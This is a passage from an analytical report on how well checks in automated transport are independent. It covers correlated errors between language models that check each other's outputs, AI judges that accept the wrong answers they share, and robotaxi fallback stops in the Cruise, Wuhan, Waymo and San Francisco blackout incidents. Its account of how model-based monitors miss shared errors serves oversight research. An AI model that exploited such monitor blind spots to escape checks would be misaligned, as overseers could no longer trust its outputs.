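| Shared cause | What it could defeat | A more independent arrangement |
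|---|---|---|
| The same camera image | The driving software, its monitor and a remote agent watching the video | Radar, or a signal sent by the school bus itself |
| The same transcript | Two language models that interpret a controller's call | A second speech recogniser, or a clearance sent as data |
| Related models | A language model and the model that reviews its output | An ordinary program that checks fixed rules |
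| One overloaded operator | A controller's instruction and the check of its readback | A second person, or fewer aircraft for each controller |

Errors in a shared transcript are easy to overlook. The Dutch recogniser transcribed "direct RAVLO" as "to the right hello". Two excellent language models given that transcript could both extract a turn to the right, and their agreement would seem to confirm the wrong instruction.

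An overloaded operator can make two checks more likely to miss the same error, even when no single event defeats both. Suppose each check misses 5 per cent of errors in quiet periods and 30 per cent in busy ones, and a fifth of errors occur in busy periods. Each check then misses 10 per cent on average. Even if their misses are independent within each period, 2 per cent of errors get past both checks, rather than the 1 per cent found by multiplying the averages, because both checks are weakest at the same times. Griffiths and colleagues' results for workload and fatigue make this a realistic concern where one person does both checks.

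### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A company that uses one supplier's language model to check another's may not get an independent check, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens in existing sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

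Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, but models from different companies could also do so. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing two models with better ones could reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that both make.

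Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers accepted wrong ones when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. If the model that writes a clearance and the model that checks it both treat an execution condition as an unimportant detail, the checker may approve a clearance that omits the condition.

Voting may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not reveal which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

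The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with models from the Claude and Gemini families on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

None of these studies used flight instructions or road scenes. Some wrong answers are also so plausible that even unrelated models would choose them, and multiple-choice questions may make this more likely. The results are strong enough to reject the default assumption that models make errors independently, but they do not show how often two models checking a clearance would both miss an error. Estimating that requires knowing how often both models are wrong and how often they agree when they are.

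### What researchers would need to measure

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models make the same mistake. It divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models interpret 1,000 clearances. One gets 50 wrong and the other 60, with 30 wrong in both, so at least one model is wrong on 80. If they give the same wrong answer on 24 of those 30, the measure is 24/80, or 0.30. If their errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on only about three clearances. A system that compares the two models' answers would miss the 24 shared mistakes but flag the other 56 cases, because the answers would differ.

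The same approach would work for any pair of checks. Researchers could give a readback monitor, a controller and a traffic monitor the same wrong instructions and record which instructions each one missed. They would have to report the results for wrong values and missing conditions separately, because a check could catch most errors on average and still almost never catch a missing condition. They would also need a large sample of correct instructions to measure false alarms.

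The amount of data needed is manageable. With 1,000 wrong readbacks, two unrelated checks that each miss 10 per cent would both miss about 10 of them, and the pair with a shared cause would both miss about 26. If 1 per cent of readbacks are wrong, researchers would need about 100,000 exchanges to find that many. At the pace of the Icelandic recordings, that is about 350 hours of speech.

Researchers could test how much a shared input matters by running the second check twice, once on the transcript the first check used and once on a transcript from a different speech recogniser. If the number of errors that both checks missed fell sharply with the different transcript, the shared transcript would be a large part of the problem. Tests of people would need to present wrong advice as rarely as it would occur in service, over shifts of normal length, and include a comparison group that received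 no advice.

For the school bus, a company could replay recorded encounters in simulation, insert a wrong answer from the remote agent, and measure how often the car stayed stopped anyway. It could also measure how often the car refused a correct answer after the bus had folded in its stop arms.

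## Whether stopping or refusing is a safe response

A driverless car that rejects a remote agent's answer usually stays where it is. This is safe if the car is waiting for a school bus, but not if it is on a railway crossing. If a person or a monitor can refuse an instruction, the vehicle needs a fallback action.

### What each vehicle can do instead

| Vehicle | Usual fallback | Time available | Where the fallback is dangerous |
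|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Brake to a stop | About a minute to stop from 144 km/h, then often hours | In a tunnel with a fire on board |
| Driverless car | Stop in the lane or pull over | About five seconds to stop from 72 km/h, then perhaps seconds before another car arrives | On a fast road or a railway crossing, or with a person under the car |
| Airliner | Continue as previously cleared, climb, or circle in a holding pattern | Seconds if another aircraft is close, otherwise until fuel runs low | Near high ground or other traffic |
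| Small drone | Hover, return to its take-off point or land | Minutes, depending on the battery | Above people, or with obstacles on the way back |

Braking works well for trains because the signals behind a stopped train stay red. A car that stops in a traffic lane depends on other drivers to notice it. An airline pilot who can't accept a clearance replies "unable" and normally continues under the previous one while the controller works out another.

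Developers of driverless cars call the stopped state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the engineering standard defining this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk may still be large. Unnecessary stops also cause harm. Engadget reports that sudden braking injured test drivers, and that the cars were often braking for debris that wasn't there.

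### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the car, which had no passengers. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

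| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
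| 5.8 | Wheel slip causes the car to begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and she survived with severe injuries. It was following a fallback procedure meant to make the road safer by clearing the lane. Its software had lost track of her, although her legs were in a side camera's view throughout. The car stopped the second time only because her body made a wheel spin; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

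The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so no remote agent could have intervened in time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging if it had waited for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. However, the car had registered a side impact and was no longer tracking the pedestrian. A rule requiring confirmation would have worked only if it covered every significant collision, including those where the car had no record of a person nearby.

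Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a collision-detection subsystem that could make a car pull over when it should have stayed stopped. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2023).

### Stopping on a ring road in Wuhan

Stopping put passengers in danger in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless cars stopped in the road. The cars were run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Some stopped in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, and their passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five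 minutes, but nobody came. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that people were inside the cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the cars stopped, says that they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) said that customer service had blamed a network fault, which fits 凤凰网科技's explanation. But Baidu had still not published the cause, or what it had changed, when FintecDaily reported in September that the service had partly restarted on the city's outskirts.

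If the explanation is right, the fallback turned one communications failure into more than 100 obstructions. Each car may have had working cameras and brakes and been able to reach a safer place by itself. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or remote assistance to cope using its own on-board system, according to 凤凰网科技.

### Reversing off the tracks in San Diego

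On 16 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks beside San Diego's County Center/Little Italy station, and the crossing gates came down. The car reversed through a lowered gate and left the tracks before the train arrived. The city's transit agency is investigating, and Waymo did not answer questions about the incident, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* gives the date as 17 November and cites local reports that the car had made a wrong turn.

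TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways* says nobody was on board. Mondo, a Bosnian news site, cites a station guard who said two passengers got out when they saw the gates coming down. Both accounts can be right, because the guard also said the car was empty by the time it reversed. Nobody was hurt.

Breaking the gate was probably the best choice left. Rail safety organisations advise drivers trapped between gates to drive through them, and the arms are made to break away. A monitor that blocked every movement towards an obstacle could have kept the car on the tracks. Neither Waymo nor the transit agency has said whether the decision to reverse came from the car's software or a remote agent's suggestion. Stopping on the tracks was still the more serious mistake.

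Waymo had similar problems earlier in the year. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) describes a passenger in Phoenix who fled a car stopped on light-rail tracks in January. In Austin on 7 March, a car stopped between a crossing arm and the rails. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the warning lights had just begun to flash and the car could not stop before the arm without risking being hit from behind.

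The car in Austin stopped a little over 8 feet from the rails. Texas guidance calls for at least 15 feet, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*. The car seems to have stayed that close to the tracks to avoid the vehicle behind it. Waymo told Land Line that its cars had safely crossed railways millions of times, so such cases are rare. But a collision with a train could kill many people.

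### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that these requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

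Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area during those hours, so its figure must refer to stops. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

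A small share of the stops did not resolve on their own. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

A short calculation shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 200 cars ask for help at the same moment, each needs one minute of an agent's time, and 20 agents are on duty:

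$$T = \frac{200 \text{ cars}}{20 \text{ agents}} \times 1 \text{ minute} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

The first 20 cars get an agent at once. The last 20 wait nine minutes for an agent and another minute for the answer. The average wait for an agent is 4.5 minutes. If 30 new requests then arrive every minute, the agents can answer only 20, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes about 15 minutes to reach an agent. A car that gets moving may also meet another dark signal a few streets later and rejoin the queue.

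Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, the agents could help every car about once every 43 minutes. But if a blackout in one city made 400 cars each ask for help every five minutes, they would make 80 requests a minute, more than all 70 agents could answer even if they ignored every other city. Two weeks after publishing these totals, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA.

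In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the outage, Smith considered whether the cars had instead lost their wireless connection or rejected the agents' advice. A lost connection is plausible for some cars, since the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More agents would not have helped those cars. Waymo's filing supports a third possibility that Smith raised, a poorly managed queue. Koopman likewise told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

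Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. If 180 of the 200 cars in the example no longer needed to ask, the agents could answer the other 20 in one minute. But more cars then cross dark intersections without human confirmation, in the unusual conditions where its supporters would most want it.

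Waymo also told the supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system. Triage would not shorten the ten minutes in the example, but an agent could first answer a car that was blocking an ambulance. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering the car at the front may free several behind it.

Despite these changes, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A fix for dark traffic lights may do little to help the cars handle crowds and closed streets.

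### Designs that offer more than a stop

With graded fallbacks, a car could continue slowly to a side street, pull over if it could not reach one, and stop in its lane only as a last resort. After a collision, it would stay still. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition, so that a car could no longer meet the definition by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. The evidence for grading comes mostly from failures like those in Wuhan and San Francisco, where a single response did not suit every place. Cruise's car already had more than one response, but it used the wrong one because it had misread the collision.

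Some of Waymo's US remote staff have an option between leaving a car stopped and having it drive on: they can prompt it to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported in February that the staff had never used this option outside training.

Operators can also decide in advance where vehicles may stop. ETCS can warn trains about stretches where they should not stop, such as tunnels. Gizmodo reports that during the San Francisco blackout, Waymo parked some cars at the roadside until they could return to their depots in stages. This kept those cars from adding to the jams, though it does not show that a city has enough safe places to park a whole fleet. After the Austin incident, Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it ran more tests. The San Diego car stopped on tracks eight months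 later, which suggests that ruling out one kind of crossing at a time is too slow.

An expiry time helps prevent a vehicle from acting on a permission after the conditions behind it have changed. At some airports without a working tower, US controllers already issue departure clearances that become void if the aircraft has not taken off by a stated time. A remote agent's "proceed" could similarly expire after a few seconds. Waymo's median one-way connection delay is only 150 to 250 milliseconds, but the scene can change while the agent studies it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that companies set their own limits on network delay.

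Only permissions should expire like this, not orders to stop, such as the one a police officer reportedly gave before Waymo's crash in May. Aviation has long used expiry times, but Waymo's description of remote assistance does not mention them, and their effect on driverless cars would need testing.

Priority rules determine what a vehicle does when two commands conflict. The rule that a TCAS command outranks a controller has the best evidence, because the Überlingen collision showed the danger of not having it. On the road, such a rule might prioritize leaving a railway track over avoiding damage to a gate, and an emergency official's message over a passenger's destination. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. But a badly chosen ranking can create a new hazard, as Waymo's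 did when its cars prioritized clearing the way over waiting for a school bus.

### Aircraft without a pilot on board

Small drones are a poor guide to how a larger pilotless aircraft should refuse an instruction. A quadcopter can hover while its operator decides what to do, or land in a field. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, and over a city it may have nowhere to land. Switching to a trusted flight controller can keep it level, but a person or another system still has to decide where it goes next. Auto GCAS pulls a fighter up and then leaves that decision to the pilot.

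A pilotless aircraft that loses its radio link usually follows a route its operator programmed beforehand, and controllers who know the route can move other traffic away. That is manageable for one aircraft, but there is little public evidence about what would happen if a network failure cut off dozens in busy airspace, as one apparently cut off the cars in Wuhan. Researchers would also need to test what happens when the programmed route conflicts with a collision-avoidance command, and when the aircraft should rejoin the route afterwards.

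A queue is more dangerous in the air than on the road. Suppose 20 pilotless aircraft lose their links and head for the same runway, which can take one landing every two minutes. The last would land 38 minutes after the first. If it arrived with 30 minutes of fuel, it would run out eight minutes before its turn to land, even though every aircraft had followed its fallback correctly.
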